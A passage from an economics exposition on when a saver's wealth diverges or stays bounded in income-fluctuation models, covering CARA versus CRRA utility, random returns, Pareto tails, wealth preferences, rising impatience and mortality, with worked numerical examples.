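Angeletos works out the CARA case for normally distributed income, without a borrowing limit. If next year's consumption is normal with variance v, the expected value of exp(−ACₜ₊₁) is exp(−A Eₜ[Cₜ₊₁] + A²v/2). Putting this into the Euler equation and taking logarithms gives

Eₜ[Cₜ₊₁] − Cₜ = (log(βR) + A²v/2)/A

The first term is impatience and the second is precaution. Neither depends on how rich she is.

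To find v, we need to know how much of an income shock she spends. Since the expected change in consumption is the same at every level of wealth, an extra unit of resources must raise her consumption equally this year and next. If she spends a share κ of the unit, she has R(1 − κ) more next year, so R(1 − κ) must equal 1, which gives κ = 1 − 1/R. Violante finds the same share for a saver with quadratic utility.

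Take β = 0.96, R = 1.04, A = 4 and an income standard deviation of 0.5. She spends 3.85 percent of each shock, so her consumption changes have a standard deviation of 0.0192. The expected change is then

(−0.00160 + 0.00296)/4 = 0.00034

Her consumption rises by an average of 0.00034 a year. Dividing this by 0.0385 gives the average annual rise in her wealth, 0.0088. Her wealth is a random walk with upward drift, so it goes to infinity with probability one.

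The table compares her with a CRRA saver who has γ = 4 and faces the same income and return. It shows the yearly effect of each motive on consumption, in thousandths of average income. The CRRA figures use the approximation for rich savers and are least accurate in the top row.

| Consumption | CRRA: impatience | CRRA: precaution | CARA: impatience | CARA: precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | +0.92 | −0.40 | +0.74 |
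| 2 | −0.80 | +0.46 | −0.40 | +0.74 |
| 5 | −2.00 | +0.18 | −0.40 | +0.74 |
| 10 | −4.00 | +0.09 | −0.40 | +0.74 |

For the CRRA saver, precaution and impatience balance when she consumes about 1.5, and impatience is stronger above that. For the CARA saver, precaution remains stronger however much she consumes.

The saver's wealth diverges slowly. After a century, upward drift has added less than one year's income to her wealth, while luck has typically moved it by five years' income in either direction. The drift exceeds the typical effect of luck only after about 3,200 years.

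Leaving out the borrowing limit probably makes little difference to the direction of the drift. Under the formula, she spends 0.953 plus 3.85 percent of her resources, so her spending would be negative only if she owed almost 25 years' income. A tighter limit should make her save more, if anything.

CARA shifts the boundary between falling and rising wealth, but in this example it shifts it only a little. The drift is zero when

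log(βR) = −A²v/2

which here means a return of 3.88 percent, compared with 4.17 percent for βR = 1. At a return of 3 percent, her wealth would drift down by 0.08 a year. As Angeletos notes, average savings under CARA are finite at only one return below 1/β, whereas under CRRA they are finite at all of them.

He also finds it disturbing that risk aversion under CARA doesn't depend on wealth, and thinks constant relative risk aversion is more reasonable. The CARA saver's behaviour is hard to believe at high wealth. When she consumes 10, her marginal utility is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, yet she still saves to protect herself against losing half a year's wages.

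### Conditions that restore the ceiling

Schechtman and Escudero also give a condition that rules their example out. It requires

−log u′(C)/log C

to approach a finite limit as consumption grows, so that marginal utility eventually falls roughly like a power of consumption. For CRRA utility, the expression equals γ at every level of consumption above 1. For CARA utility it is AC/log C, which has no finite limit. When the condition holds, βR is below 1 and income draws are independent and bounded, wealth has a ceiling.

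Later work uses weaker assumptions. Rabault (2002), in *When do borrowing constraints bind?*, assumes only that absolute risk aversion falls to zero as consumption grows. Açıkgöz requires only the slightly weaker condition that absolute risk aversion keeps coming arbitrarily close to zero as consumption grows. He also allows next year's income to depend on this year's, as long as income takes finitely many values.

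An approximation for any smooth utility function shows why absolute risk aversion matters. Write A(C) for absolute risk aversion and P(C) for absolute prudence, −u‴(C)/u″(C). Expanding the Euler equation as before gives

E[Δ] ≈ log(βR)/A(C) + P(C)v/2

If A(C) falls to zero, the impatience term becomes more and more negative, without limit. The variance v can't exceed the variance of income, because the saver never spends more than the full income shock. With the usual utility functions, prudence also fades, so impatience outweighs the precautionary motive at high enough consumption.

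For example, suppose A(C) is 1/√C. Relative risk aversion is then √C, which rises without limit, reaching 10 at a consumption of 100 and 100 at a consumption of 10,000. But the impatience term at βR = 0.9984 goes from −0.016 to −0.16 a year between those levels, and with bounded income, wealth still has a ceiling. A ceiling therefore doesn't require bounded relative risk aversion. Stachurski and Toda need that assumption, or something close to it, because they compare the tails of wealth and income when income has no maximum.

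Wealth does not always diverge when these conditions fail. If the CARA saver's income has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, her precautionary term falls to 0.03 thousandths, well below the impatience term of 0.40 thousandths. Her wealth drifts down by about 0.01 a year, and with a borrowing limit it would keep returning to low levels. It would still have no ceiling, because any income more than 0.01 above average makes her richer, however wealthy she already is.

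### Changing risk preferences

Recent work has found other motives that stay strong at high wealth, but its main results concern saving rates. In *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics*, first posted in November 2025, Ma, Song and Toda (2026) define the saving rate as the change in wealth divided by total income, excluding capital losses. They want to explain why the rich save so much, and report that the saving rate of the wealthiest 1 percent in the United States has risen from about 43 to over 54 percent of disposable income since the 1980s.

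For a CRRA saver with constant preferences and a safe positive return, the saving rate and divergence go together. As she gets richer, her saving rate approaches

(Þ − 1)/((R − 1)Þ/R)

which is positive exactly when Þ is above 1. At a 4 percent return and γ = 2, it is −2 percent for β = 0.96 and 25 percent for β = 0.98. The CARA saver already breaks this link. With resources of 10,000, she has an income of about 386 and adds 0.0088 to her wealth on average. Her saving rate is close to zero, and her wealth diverges anyway.

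Ma and colleagues let risk aversion, γ, change over time. If the saver might become less risk averse next year, the share of wealth she spends this year goes to zero as she gets richer, and her saving rate goes to 100 percent. This happens because marginal utility falls more slowly with consumption when risk aversion is lower. At a consumption of 1,000, marginal utility is one billionth with γ = 3 and one millionth with γ = 2. A rich saver with γ = 3 today therefore saves mostly for the possibility that γ will be 2 next year, even if that chance is small.

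We can put a limit on her spending by counting only that possibility. Suppose her γ is 3 now and will be 2 next year with probability p. She can't consume more next year than her savings and wages allow. If we ignore wages, the Euler equation implies

C^(−3) ≥ βRp(RM)^(−2)

so her consumption grows at most in proportion to M^(2/3). With p = 0.1 and the usual β and R, she spends at most 2.2 percent of a fortune worth a million years' income and 0.22 percent of one worth a billion. For a fortune of a thousand years' income the limit is 22 percent, which hardly restricts her. This simple bound therefore says little about actual rich households, though they may spend much less than it allows.

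A saving rate near 100 percent need not make wealth diverge, because the saver may spend heavily once her preferences change. Suppose she has no wages and faces no risk, and her γ alternates between 3 and 2. Linking one low-γ year to the next through two Euler equations gives

Cₜ₊₂ = (βR)^(2/2) Cₜ = βR Cₜ

With β = 0.96 and R = 1.04, she spends 7.7 percent of her wealth in each low-γ year. If she has 13 million, she spends a million. The next year she spends only about 10,000, or 0.08 percent of her wealth, and her saving rate is 98 percent. Yet her wealth still shrinks by about 0.16 percent every two years. It grows in the long run only if βR is above 1, just as with constant preferences.

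Spending in the low-γ years depends on how preferences change later. For example, if the saver is certain to become permanently more risk averse, the share of her wealth that she spends beforehand approaches 100 percent as she gets richer. She will have little use for a large fortune afterwards, because her marginal utility will fall steeply as her consumption rises.

### Utility from wealth

A saver may also value wealth directly, for the status it brings or because she enjoys the thought of leaving it to her children. Ma and Toda (2026), in *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption*, first posted in September 2025, add a second utility function to the usual one. Its marginal utility is kW^(−η), where W is wealth, k is the weight on wealth and η determines how fast its appeal fades. With a safe return, the Euler equation away from the borrowing limit becomes

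Cₜ^(−γ) = βR(Cₜ₊₁^(−γ) + kWₜ₊₁^(−η))

A saved unit now pays off twice, once as future consumption and once as wealth.

If η is below γ, the marginal utility of wealth falls more slowly than that of consumption. Dropping the consumption term from the right side shows that C can grow at most in proportion to W^(η/γ), so the share of wealth she spends goes to zero. If η equals γ, the share usually stays positive but is lower than it would be without the taste for wealth. If η is above γ, the taste for wealth stops mattering to the very rich.

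Ma and Toda first illustrate this with a saver who lives for two years and earns no wages. With β = 0.96, R = 1.04 and γ = 2, she would spend 51 percent of her wealth in the first year if she didn't care about wealth itself. With η = 1 and k = 1, she spends 9.7 percent if her wealth is 100, 1.0 percent if it is 10,000 and 0.1 percent if it is a million.

Over an infinite life with a safe positive return, this motive can make wealth diverge even though βR is below 1. Once the share she spends drops below the sustainable share, her wealth grows every year. For a saver without wages, we can find the level at which this begins by looking for wealth that stays constant. Her consumption is then W(R − 1)/R, and the Euler equation gives, for γ = 2 and η = 1,

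W = ((1 − βR)/(βR)) × (R/(R − 1))²/k

At β = 0.96 and R = 1.04, the wealth threshold is 1.083/k, or 1,083 if k is 0.001. A saver who starts with 1,000 gradually spends her fortune, while one who starts with 1,200 keeps getting richer forever. Neither faces any risk, so caution plays no part in either outcome.

The zero share does not always make wealth diverge. Ma and Toda calibrate a model in which people face income risk, change occupations and earn risky investment returns. With the taste for wealth, the model reproduces the steep rise in saving rates towards the top. Without it, the saving rates of the richest are sharply negative. Wealth still has a distribution with a Pareto tail, but the taste for wealth lowers the tail's exponent from 2.9 to 1.4. About 4 percent of the households above a high threshold then have more than ten times that amount, compared with about 0.13 percent without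 the taste for wealth.

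## Uncertain returns

So far, almost every saver has earned the same return every year. If the return varies, βR can be above 1 in some years and below 1 in others, and there is more than one average to compare with 1. Suppose a saver has β = 0.95 and R is either 1.5 or 0.7 each year, with equal probability. The mean of βR is 1.045, which suggests that her wealth diverges, but the product of βR over many years typically shrinks. This is because most long histories contain about as many good years as bad ones, and one of each multiplies her savings by only 1.05, or 0.948 after two years of discounting. The expected logarithm of βR measures this typical change, and here it is −0.027 per year.

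Neither average settles what happens to her wealth, because the outcome also depends on her risk aversion.

### The expected logarithm of βR

The supermartingale argument carries over to random returns once we replace (βR)ᵗ with the product of the actual discounted returns:

Λₜ = βR₁ × βR₂ × … × βRₜ

By the same steps as before, consumption diverges if Λₜ goes to infinity.

The logarithm of Λₜ is a sum, so its long-run behaviour depends on the average of log(βR). Chamberlain and Wilson assume that returns are stationary and ergodic, so their probabilities do not change over time and the long-run average along a single history equals the expected value. If E[log(βR)] is a positive number ν, then log Λₜ eventually stays above νt/2, so Λₜ goes to infinity. By their Theorem 5, the saver's consumption then diverges with probability one, provided she receives some income at some date. If returns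 are equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.7, the theorem applies when β is above 0.976.

Theorem 6 covers the case where the expected logarithm is exactly zero. Log Λₜ then has no drift, so the outcome depends on its random swings. Chamberlain and Wilson also require that the influence of past returns fade fast enough and that the swings have positive variance in the long run. Under these conditions, log Λₜ eventually passes every level, and so does consumption, even if the saver's income is certain. But consumption may fall back each time, so the theorem establishes only that its peaks are unbounded. A safe return with βR equal to 1 fails the variance requirement, and consumption can then diverge only if income is random.

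The example of a saver with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and no labor income shows why the theorem's conclusion can't be strengthened. She spends the share 1 − β of her wealth whatever the return, so her wealth is multiplied by βR each period. At β = 0.976, her wealth rises by 46 percent or falls by 32 percent each period, and one rise cancels one fall. The logarithm of her wealth therefore follows a coin-toss random walk. After a hundred periods she is typically about 45 times richer or poorer than at the start. In the long run her wealth reaches a million times its starting level, returns to that level, and falls to a millionth of it, each infinitely often. The theorem requires bounded utility, which she doesn't have, but her consumption still behaves as the theorem describes.

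Chamberlain and Wilson also consider a saver who chooses among several risky assets. Her consumption diverges if Λₜ goes to infinity for at least one portfolio that she could add to her holdings without selling short, even if she would never choose that portfolio. Suppose β is 0.97 and she can hold both cash, which earns nothing, and the asset that returns 1.5 or 0.7. Neither meets this condition alone, since the expected logarithm of βR is −0.030 for cash and −0.006 for the risky asset. If she keeps two thirds of her savings in the risky asset, rebalancing every period, her return is 1.33 or 0.8, and the expected logarithm rises to +0.002. If her utility is bounded, we can therefore conclude, without working out her best portfolio, that her consumption diverges.

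### An exact solution

We can now return to the saver with β = 0.95 and let her have γ = 2 and no labor income. Suppose she saves a fixed share s of her wealth W each period. With CRRA utility, the Euler equation becomes

((1 − s)W)^(−γ) = β E[R((1 − s)RsW)^(−γ)]

W and 1 − s cancel, which leaves

s = (βE[R^(1−γ)])^(1/γ)

Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu (2015), in *The wealth distribution in Bewley economies with capital income risk*, credit this solution to Levhari and Srinivasan (1969). With a safe return, s equals Þ/R.

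When γ = 2, the share of wealth she saves is the square root of β times the mean of 1/R. With β = 0.95 and a mean of 1.0476, this share is 0.9976, so she spends about 0.24 percent of her wealth each period. Returns raise the expected logarithm of her wealth by 0.0244 a period and her spending lowers it by 0.0024, a net gain of about 0.022. Her wealth and consumption therefore grow without bound with probability one, even though the expected logarithm of βR is negative.

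If half of the returns over a hundred periods are good and half are bad, the saver ends up nine times richer. Before the returns are known, though, she has a 31 percent chance of ending up poorer than she started.

A mean of βR above 1 doesn't guarantee that wealth grows without bound either. A saver with logarithmic utility and the same β and returns saves only 95 percent of her wealth. The logarithm of her wealth falls by 0.027 a period on average, so her wealth shrinks to zero.

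The difference between them is precaution against losing capital. We can write the expected change in log wealth as

(E[log(βR)] + log E[R^(1−γ)] − E[log R^(1−γ)])/γ

The last two terms together measure precaution. By Jensen's inequality, their sum is never negative, and it is zero when γ is 1 or the return is safe. For the saver with γ = 2, it is 0.071, enough to outweigh the −0.027 from discounting. Unlike precaution against wage risk, this precaution does not shrink as she gets richer, because a bad return takes 30 percent of her savings however large they are.

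The next table gives the discount factors above which wealth typically grows when the return is 1.5 or 0.7. The last column uses the existence condition for savers without labor income, which requires βE[R^(1−γ)] to be below 1 when γ is not 1. Ma and Toda prove this condition for random returns too.

| γ | Wealth typically grows if β is above | No optimal plan if β is at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.958 | 0.970 |
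| 1 | 0.976 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.958 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.955 |
| 3 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

At γ = 1, the boundary is where the expected logarithm of βR is zero. At γ = 2, it happens to be where the mean of βR is 1. At γ = 3, the saver's wealth grows even if she discounts each period by a quarter. The example with β = 0.95 is also close to having no solution, since she would have no optimal plan at γ = 2.05.

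### Savers who also earn wages

There is no exact formula when the saver earns wages. Ma and colleagues' work on the income fluctuation problem gives one set of conditions for an optimal plan to exist and a further set for wealth to have a stationary distribution. Their results allow returns, wages and even the discount factor to vary and depend on one another, and don't require utility to be bounded.

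An optimal plan exists if the average n-year discount factor and the average of Λₙ both shrink as n grows, and if wages and the marginal utility of living on wages alone both have finite means. If β is fixed and each year's return is an independent draw, the first two requirements become β < 1 and βE[R] < 1.

When good and bad returns come in runs, the average return in a single year isn't enough. Suppose R is 1.3 or 0.8, with a mean of 1.05. With independent draws, average growth over two years is 1.05², or 1.1025. If each draw lasts for two years, it is (1.69 + 0.64)/2 = 1.165, equivalent to 7.9 percent a year instead of 5. Ma and colleagues therefore use long-run mean growth, which for returns is

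G_R = lim (E[R₁R₂…Rₙ])^(1/n)

as n goes to infinity. Persistence raises G_R but leaves the expected logarithm of the return unchanged.

For a stationary distribution, the saver must also not save too much. Ma and colleagues look for a share s̄ below 1 such that, even without wages, she would rather consume than save more than s̄ of her resources. With wages she has less need to save, so s̄ is an upper limit on her saving rate. For CRRA utility and independent returns, it is the share from the exact solution. Her resources then satisfy

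Mₜ₊₁ ≤ Rₜ₊₁s̄Mₜ + Yₜ₊₁

If returns are independent, a saver's expected resources next year are at most s̄E[R] times this year's, plus average wages, where s̄ is the upper limit on her saving rate. When s̄E[R] is below 1, expected resources can't grow without bound, so wealth has a stationary distribution. If returns depend on the past, the condition is s̄G_R < 1, where G_R is long-run mean return growth.

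For γ of at least 1 and independent returns, this condition is stricter than βE[R] < 1. To ensure a unique stationary distribution, Ma and colleagues also require some chance of a long spell of low wages, during which rich households lose their advantage in wealth. In the long run, the share of time any household spends above a given level of wealth then equals the share of all households above that level at one time.

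The paper's example uses returns on Norwegian financial wealth from 1993 to 2003, which averaged about 3 percent with a standard deviation of 4 percent. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1.5, the conditions hold. If we treat the returns as independent and lognormal, s̄ is 0.957 and s̄E[R] is 0.986.

Riskier returns can violate the second condition while the first still holds. In the following table, β is 0.951, the mean return is 4.1 percent, and the logarithm of the return is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15. The mean of βR is 0.990, so if the return were a safe 4.1 percent, wealth would stay bounded whenever wages are bounded. The growth rates are for a saver so rich that her wages no longer matter.

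| γ | Share spent | Growth of mean wealth | Growth of typical wealth | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | −1.0% | −2.1% | Stationary |
| 1.5 | 4.0% | −0.1% | −1.2% | Stationary |
| 2 | 3.3% | +0.6% | −0.5% | Stationary, infinite mean |
| 3 | 2.1% | +1.9% | +0.8% | Diverges |
| 5 | 0 | +4.0% | +2.9% | Diverges |

Ma and colleagues' condition requires the third column to be negative, so it holds only in the first two rows. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At γ = 2, the mean grows because a few savers are extraordinarily lucky, but the typical rich saver gets poorer and eventually returns to ordinary wealth. At γ = 3, typical wealth also grows, so rich savers no longer tend to return to ordinary wealth.

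### How luck produces a Pareto tail

A household's wealth can grow past any level even when the wealth distribution is stationary. Ma and colleagues point out that, in many cases their theorem covers, an infinitely lived household's wealth will exceed any given level with probability one. Benhabib and colleagues prove that the stationary distribution has no upper bound when returns and wages are independent draws and sufficiently high returns are possible.

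The distribution then has a Pareto tail, and we can find its exponent by asking what reproduces itself. Suppose savers carry forward a share s of their wealth and the proportion with more than x is kx^(−α) for large x. Ignoring wages, a saver with return R will have more than x next year if she has more than x/(sR) now. Averaging over returns, the proportion above x next year is

kx^(−α) × E[(sR)^α]

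This equals the present proportion if E[(sR)^α] is 1. For the earlier saver whose resources are multiplied by 1.17 in good years and 0.72 in bad ones, α is about 3.2. Roughly 1 in 1,500 of the savers above a high threshold then has more than ten times that threshold. Wages don't affect the exponent, but without them everyone's wealth would shrink towards zero.

In the first three rows of the table, the same calculation gives exponents of 1.9, 1.1 and 0.4. A Pareto tail has a finite mean only if α is above 1, which for a fixed saving share is equivalent to sE[R] < 1. The stationarity condition therefore also keeps average wealth finite. Benhabib and colleagues and Ma and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for optimal savers, whose saving share varies with wealth. They show that the tail is at least as thick as some power law. Stachurski and Toda showed that with a safe return, wealth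 can have such a tail only if income does.

The explanation implies that consumption has a tail at least as thick as that of wealth. If every rich household spends at least 4 percent of its wealth, for example, then everyone with more than 25 million spends more than a million a year. Hu finds a thinner tail for consumption than for wealth in household surveys. The estimated exponents for consumption are 4.1 in Germany, 3.4 in Italy and 3.2 in Australia, well above the wealth exponents of 1.6 to 2.1, and all three gaps remain significant after a correction for testing several countries. If these tails follow power laws, the share of wealth spent must fall towards zero for almost all rich households. But the stationarity condition rests on a saving limit s̄ below 1, which keeps that share above zero.

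### When the rich save nearly everything

In the last row of the table, the share spent falls to zero as wealth grows. Ma and Toda, in their work on the saving rate of the rich, show that for CRRA utility and independent returns this happens when

βE[R^(1−γ)] ≥ 1

provided that βE[R] is below 1 and the saver's wages meet the conditions for an optimal plan. Without wages she would have no optimal plan at all. Wages give her something to live on however badly her investments do, so a plan exists, but as she gets richer she behaves more and more like someone who puts off all consumption.

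With γ of 1 or less, the condition can't hold. With γ above 1, R^(1−γ) is largest when returns are lowest. At γ = 5, it is about 4.2 for a return of 0.7 and only 0.2 for a return of 1.5. So if savings can lose value, the average of R^(1−γ) reaches the threshold once γ is high enough. For the returns in the table, this happens at a γ of about 4.7. If returns depend on a changing state, such as being a worker or an entrepreneur, the average becomes a matrix of averages, one for each change of state, and the matrix's largest eigenvalue replaces βE[R^(1−γ)].

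To see whether this could happen in practice, Ma and Toda calibrated a model to American data. Workers earn a safe return of 0.65 percent a year, and entrepreneurs keep 64 percent of their wealth in assets that behave like the stock market. A family passes its wealth to heirs about every 25 years and pays an estate tax of 40 percent. When γ is above roughly 3, the share of wealth that the rich spend approaches zero as their wealth grows, but very slowly. At γ = 4, the share is still falling at wealth of ten billion times a worker's monthly wage.

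The estate tax seems to drive this result, since workers in the model have no other way to lose wealth. At γ = 4, losing 40 percent makes R^(1−γ) 4.6 times as large, and the yearly value of βE[R^(1−γ)] for workers is about 1.09. Without the tax, it would be about 0.94 for workers and 0.87 for entrepreneurs, so the rich would spend a positive share. The calibration therefore depends on families saving as carefully to protect their heirs from the tax as they would to protect themselves from a crash.

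The authors have since become more doubtful. In their later paper on the taste for wealth, Ma and Toda cite an argument by Gaillard and colleagues that plausible calibrations are unlikely to meet the condition. In the paper on changing risk preferences, Ma and colleagues call the required combination of returns, discounting and preferences restrictive.

Saving nearly everything also doesn't necessarily make wealth outgrow income. In the calibrated model, income grows by 1.9 percent a year, so a worker who saves everything at a return of 0.65 percent falls behind even before the estate tax. The ratio of wealth to income still has a stationary distribution, with a Pareto exponent close to the one in the data.

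### Conditional impatience

Toda (2026), in *Conditional Impatience and Concavity of Consumption Functions*, uses yet another version of βR < 1. A saving problem satisfies conditional impatience if, at every date and whatever has happened so far,

Eₜ[βₜ₊₁Rₜ₊₁] ≤ 1

The discounted return may be above 1 in some outcomes as long as its expected value, given what the saver knows, is not.

The condition is meant to make the consumption function concave. Toda considers savers with a finite horizon, whose discount factors, returns, incomes and borrowing limits may all be random. Under conditional impatience, the consumption function is concave in every such problem if and only if −u″/u‴, the inverse of absolute prudence, is a concave function of consumption, C. For CRRA utility, −u″/u‴ is C/(γ + 1), which is linear and therefore concave. Toda's new example is a utility function for which −u″/u‴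 is C/(γ + 1 + dC), where d is a positive constant. With this utility function, relative risk aversion rises without limit as consumption grows.

The limit of 1 comes from the Euler equation, which weights each outcome's marginal utility by its probability times βR. If the weights add up to 1, they act as probabilities, and the saver's consumption today is a kind of average of her possible consumption tomorrow. This averaging preserves concavity, as do weights that add up to less than 1. If the weights can add up to even slightly more than 1, only utility functions in the HARA class (hyperbolic absolute risk aversion) guarantee a concave consumption function in every problem. This class includes CRRA and CARA utility, which therefore don't need conditional impatience for concavity.

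Neither a concave consumption function nor conditional impatience guarantees that wealth stays bounded. Wealth diverges for the saver with γ = 3 in the table of lognormal returns, whose mean βR is 0.990, and for the earlier CARA saver, whose βR is 0.9984. The saver whose return is 1.5 or 0.7 violates conditional impatience at β = 0.95 and has a linear consumption function, but with logarithmic utility her wealth shrinks to zero.

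## Satiation, rising impatience and limited lifetimes

The divergence theorem for βR above 1 assumes that the saver always wants more, that she discounts the future at the same rate however much she consumes, and that she lives forever. Dropping any one of these assumptions can keep wealth bounded, but only under further conditions.

### Bounded utility is not satiation

As the example of u(C) = C/(1 + C) showed, a bound on utility doesn't stop wealth from diverging. One step in the proof by Chamberlain and Wilson shows how much wealth is enough to bring a saver to any given level of consumption. Suppose that utility in any year lies between 0 and 1. Lifetime utility is then at most 1/(1 − β). Because each unit of wealth is worth less than the one before, the last of M units adds at most 1/((1 − β)M). An optimal saver's marginal utility is never above the marginal value of her wealth, so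 she consumes at least C whenever

M ≥ 1/((1 − β)u′(C))

With the same utility function and β = 0.99, she consumes at least 5 once her wealth reaches 3,600, and at least 100 once it reaches about a million. For any consumption level C at which u′(C) is positive, there is a finite level of wealth at which she consumes at least C.

Satiation means that marginal utility is exactly zero at and above some finite level of consumption. The right side is then infinite, and the saver has no reason to consume more, however wealthy she is. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey gave two reasons why enjoyment might stop rising with capital. Either more capital no longer brings more income or leisure, or people have reached the greatest enjoyment they can conceive of. A saver with a fixed positive return always gets more income from more capital, so only the second reason can apply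 to her.

Suppose her income averages 1, she is satiated at a consumption of 5, and the return is 4 percent. If she could count on earning 1 every year, savings of 100 would pay for the other 4. But if she might earn nothing, perhaps for many years in a row, only the interest is safe. She then needs savings of

5/0.04 = 125

after each year's spending. The savings grow to 130, she spends 5, and 125 remain. In general the amount is the satiation level minus the worst income, divided by the interest rate. It is 250 at 2 percent interest and 50 at 10 percent, and at zero interest no finite sum is enough.

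If βR is above 1, her savings must eventually approach or exceed 125. With any smaller sum, a long enough run of years without income would force her to consume less than 5, so extra wealth would still have value to her. By the supermartingale argument, that value must go to zero.

A saver's consumption can take a long time to approach the satiation level even without risk. If marginal utility is 5 − C up to that level and β = 0.99, the Euler equation implies that the gap between 5 and her consumption is divided by 1.0296 each year, so it halves every 24 years. A saver with a certain income of 1 and initial savings of 50 starts by consuming 1.43, and her savings rise towards 100.

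Satiation removes her reason to save more, but her wealth can still grow without bound. Once she has 125, any income she earns is surplus. If she keeps spending exactly 5 a year and leaves the surplus in the bank, it earns interest, and with an income of 1 a year, after a century she has over 1,200 more than she needs. She could also give the surplus away or spend it on things she doesn't value. All these plans give her the same utility, so her wealth stays bounded only if something outside the model, such as a mild preference for giving, makes her dispose of the excess.

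### Impatience that rises with consumption

Hirofumi Uzawa proposed in 1968 that a person's discount rate might depend on how much she consumes. Wang (2006), in *An Equilibrium Model of Wealth Distribution*, uses this idea to keep wealth stationary when income is risky. Time is continuous, and the discount rate at each moment is

δ(c) = δ₀ + δ₁c

with δ₁ above zero. The more the saver has consumed in the past, the less weight she puts on everything that comes later. Her utility has constant absolute risk aversion A, the case in which caution doesn't fade with wealth. (CARA utility is negative, so discounting the future more heavily raises her lifetime total, which gives her an extra reason to consume now.)

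Wang finds that she spends r + δ₁/A of each extra unit of wealth, where r is the interest rate. With a fixed discount rate she would spend only r, and her wealth would never be pulled back. For a constant, certain income y, the solution gives

saving = (r − δ(rW + y))/(rA)

where W is her wealth and rW + y is her interest and wages together. She stops saving when this income is high enough to make her discount rate equal to the interest rate.

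Let r be 4 percent, δ₀ 2 percent, δ₁ 1 percent, and A and y both 1. If the discount rate stayed at 2 percent, her wealth would grow forever. Because it rises, she stops saving when she consumes 2, with half coming from her wage and half from the interest on wealth of 25. If she starts with nothing, she saves a quarter of her income in the first year. The gap to 25 then closes by 1 percent a year, so after a century she has about 16.

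Income risk raises the wealth target but does not remove it. Suppose income has a standard deviation of 0.5 and shocks to it fade by about 10 percent a year. Precaution then adds 0.08 to her saving each year, however rich she is, and her average wealth rises from 25 to 33. Unlike in the earlier CARA example, her impatience grows with wealth and eventually outweighs this extra saving.

In the long run, her wealth differs from its average by a weighted sum of her past income surprises, with older surprises counting for less. In the example, a surprise from 69 years ago counts half as much as a new one. If δ₁ were negative, so that richer people were more patient, she would spend less than the interest on each extra unit of wealth, and her wealth would have no stationary distribution.

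The assumption fits the data on rich households poorly. It implies that richer people draw down their wealth faster, but Wang cites evidence that the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor. Wealth in models of this kind is also less skewed than income because it averages over past incomes, but in the United States in 1992, the top 1 percent of households earned 15 percent of all income and held 30 percent of all wealth. Wang suggests that a negative δ₁ might describe the rich better in a model where people die.

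### A constant chance of death

Suppose the saver survives each year with probability L, whatever her age, and does not care what happens after she dies. Next year's utility counts only if she is alive, so her effective discount factor is βL. This lower discount factor can push patience times the return below 1.

An annuity cancels the effect. Take 1,000 savers who each put 100 into a fund that earns 4 percent. If 25 of them die during the year, the fund holds 104,000 for 975 survivors, or 106.67 each. The survivors' return is R/L, and the product is

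βL × R/L = βR

as it would be without death. Carroll and Shanker attribute this set-up to Blanchard (1985). The table compares three savers with β = 0.98, R = 1.04 and γ = 2 who are so rich that wages don't matter. The chance of death is 2.5 percent a year, which gives an expected life of 40 years.

| | No death | Death, no annuity | Death and annuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective discount factor | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
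| Survivor's return | 1.040 | 1.040 | 1.067 |
| Product | 1.019 | 0.994 | 1.019 |
| Share of wealth spent each year | 2.9% | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Growth of a survivor's wealth | +1.0% | −0.3% | +1.0% |
| Growth of the whole generation's wealth | +1.0% | −2.8% | −1.6% |

The saver with an annuity spends the largest share of her wealth, but it still grows as fast as if she were immortal. If she lives long enough, it will exceed any given level.

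### Survivors and the population

The last row of the table falls even when survivors get richer, because there are fewer of them each year. To see what this means for the whole population, suppose that newborns replace the dead, that everyone starts life with the same ratio of wealth to average income, and that average income grows by the factor G. After n years, a share Lⁿ of a generation is alive, and each survivor has Þⁿ times her initial wealth. The generation's wealth relative to total income is then (LÞ/G)ⁿ times what it was at the start. Adding up all the generations gives

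(1 − L)(1 + LÞ/G + (LÞ/G)² + …)

times the newborns' ratio. The sum is finite if LÞ/G is below 1. This is Carroll and Shanker's mortality-adjusted version of growth impatience, and it is looser than Þ/G < 1. (If savers have no annuities and take the risk of death into account, Þ must be calculated with βL instead of β.)

For the annuity holders in the table, with no income growth, LÞ is 0.984. A survivor's ratio doubles every 73 years, but only 8 percent of a generation is still alive after a century, and these survivors together hold about a fifth of the generation's original wealth. The population's ratio settles at 1.6 times that of newborns. It stays bounded only if the chance of death is above about 0.95 percent a year.

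The few who live very long hold very large fortunes, so wealth has a Pareto tail. Its exponent is −log L/log(Þ/G), which is 2.7 in this example and is above 1 exactly when LÞ/G is below 1. Investment luck adds to the spread of wealth. *The Distribution of Wealth in the Blanchard–Yaari Model* (Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu, 2016) shows that uncertain lifetimes and investment risk together can produce a double Pareto distribution, which follows one power law at the top and another at the bottom.

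Mortality also keeps the variance of permanent income finite if newborns start with average income and L times the mean of ψ² is below 1. With baseline shocks, the annual chance of death must be at least about 1 percent to meet the second condition.

All this depends on what happens to the estates. In the economy with annuities, the insurer passes them to survivors, who spend more as a result. Carroll and Shanker's economy has no annuities, and they assume that a 100 percent tax takes every estate and that the revenue vanishes. If heirs received the money instead, deaths would not remove any wealth from the economy.

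### A known last year

A saver who knows when she will die spends everything in her last year, so her wealth can't diverge. But if βR is above 1, she may get richer for most of a long life. The wealth of the saver with β = 0.98, R = 1.04, γ = 2 and no wages grows until she has about 48 years left, after which she spends more than the sustainable 3.85 percent of it each year. If she starts with 100 and has 200 years to live, her wealth peaks at about 323 and then falls to zero. Each additional 73 years of life roughly doubles the peak.

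A constant chance of death has no such effect. A saver who faces it has the same expected remaining life at 90 as at 20, so she never reaches an age at which she would run down her wealth.

### Bequests

A saver who wants to leave a bequest values the wealth she will hold when she dies. Ma and Toda show that a bequest motive combined with a constant chance of death is mathematically the same as a taste for wealth itself. The discount factor β becomes βL, where L is the probability of survival, and the weight on wealth becomes (1 − L)/L times the weight on bequests. At a 2.5 percent chance of death, the weight on wealth is about one fortieth of the weight on bequests.

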